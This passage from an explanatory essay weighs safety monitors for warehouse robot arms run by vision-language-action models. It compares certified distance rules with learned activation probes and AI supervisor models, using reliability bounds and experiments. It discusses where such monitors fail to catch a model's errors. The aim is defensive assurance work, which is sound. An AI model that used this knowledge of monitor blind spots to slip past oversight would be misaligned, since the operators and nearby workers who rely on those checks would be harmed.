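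If the arm returned control to the model as soon as the score fell below the threshold, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a machine unstable. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that the robot first make a safe stop and then, if necessary, reverse to an earlier position, look for a new plan and finally ask a person for help. Developers should report how often a robot uses each of these fallbacks as well as its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use.

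### Could the probe replace the certified rule?

A simple rule is a much better choice than the probe alone for deciding when the backup takes over, though a manufacturer might prefer the probe. A result by Littlewood and Rushby helps explain why.

Two complex channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 may tend to fail on the same demands. In the worst case they always fail together, so an assessor who doesn't know the covariance of their failures can't claim that the pair is more reliable than one channel.

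If one channel is so simple that it may have no faults at all, the chance that both channels fail on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure probability times the chance that the simple one has a fault. With the earlier example's figures of 10⁻³ and 1%, that is 10⁻⁵. The two can be multiplied because the difficulty of a demand doesn't affect whether the simple channel has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby add another 10⁻⁵ for problems that affect both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. The total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ is 50 times lower than the worst case for two complex channels.

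Both probabilities are an assessor's judgements. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) combine them by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts, without assuming that the judgements are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that the first probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the second is too, can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 10⁻⁸ of demands.

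For a monitor on a machine that runs continuously, the corresponding bound is

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

F is the rate of dangerous errors by the main controller, P is the probability that the monitor has a fault, and M is the failure rate of anything the two share. Suppose the model makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours. Developers could mathematically verify the certified distance rule, which is a few lines of code, so an assessor might accept a P of 10⁻⁴. If M is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the bound, F × P + M, is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The ISO 13849-1 calculation does not include P, so this figure could support a safety argument but not replace the PFH.

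A learned probe gets no credit under the formula. The probe's P is 1 because it has already missed errors in testing, and its M is large because it shares the camera and the early layers with the model. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a probe that misses 10% of errors would hardly qualify.

Even flawless code wouldn't solve the problem because, as Littlewood and Rushby stress, a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it checks. Developers can prove that a program requests a stop whenever the measured distance is below 1.13 metres, but not that it detects every moment when "the model is about to make a mistake", because nobody can express this as an exact condition on the activations.

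### Hazards that a scanner can't measure

The main objection to all three designs is that a scanner measures distance, so it can't detect when a vision-language-action model chooses the wrong object or misreads an instruction. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 193 failed runs of one such model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on simulated household tasks. They estimate that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in another 19%. In one run, the robot picked up a knife when it had to find a tool for peeling a cucumber.

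A misread instruction isn't itself a hazardous event, so the objection is weaker than it first appears. If the misreading makes the arm swing towards a worker, the scanner will stop the arm just as it would after any other error. The objection still holds when the arm keeps its distance but creates a danger anyway, for instance by putting a leaking canister of solvent on the cart instead of the blue box.

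Conventional safeguards can prevent many of these cases. The arm could scan an item's barcode before lifting it off the shelf, or weigh it and compare the result with the order. The manufacturer could make the arm accept instructions only from a fixed list. Better still, the warehouse could remove the hazard by storing solvents where the arm can't reach them.

A probe could add a warning when the model seems to be losing track of its task. It would be less useful if the model had misread the instruction, because the activations might then look like those of a normal attempt to pick up the canister. The named features studied by Ahmed and colleagues might eventually help with this. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, their monitor can indicate whether the model triggered the grip too early or had the bowl's position wrong. They also checked that the features affect the robot's behaviour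 by holding the feature for each of 14 motions at a high value in OpenVLA. For 12 of the motions, the robot moved that way in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. If a feature identified the chosen object as reliably, ordinary software could check that object against the order.

The number of false alarms a machine can tolerate also depends on what each alarm triggers. The six false alarms an hour in an earlier example would be a nuisance if each one stopped the arm. If a worker only has to look at a picture and confirm the item, at 10 seconds per alarm, they would take up one minute an hour. A probe too unreliable to trigger a protective stop could still be worth using to request these checks, provided the worker doesn't start confirming everything without looking.

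A separate AI model can check the instruction without reading the first model's activations. Shen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to follow the robot's progress, rephrase the instruction when necessary and briefly take control if that didn't work. In 200 simulated scenes, this raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. Of the 85 runs that had failed without GPT-6 Astra, 37 succeeded with it, but 11 of the 115 runs that had succeeded without it failed.

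These figures measure completed tasks, not prevented injuries. By default, the supervisor checked progress only after every eight seconds of simulated motion, by which time an arm could have lifted the wrong item. In the cucumber run, the supervisor's instruction was to fetch the green-handled peeler, but the robot delivered the knife before the supervisor took control. In a separate review, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a step still didn't reach their goal after the supervisor intervened.

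Learned filters can also handle physical hazards that are hard to describe in equations. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies the barrier idea to a robot that could spill the contents of a bag. No scanner can measure whether the bag is about to spill, so the filter uses a network that predicts how the scene will change. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. A simpler filter that switched between two modes barely let the robot move the bag. Smoother barrier functions are meant to solve this problem.

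In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that a guard may itself need AI when the task depends on perception, but they want such guards to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. None of these experiments shows this to the level a protective stop requires. If choosing the wrong object could kill someone, and neither a barcode nor a change to the warehouse can prevent it, the manufacturer should exclude that task from the arm's permitted uses.
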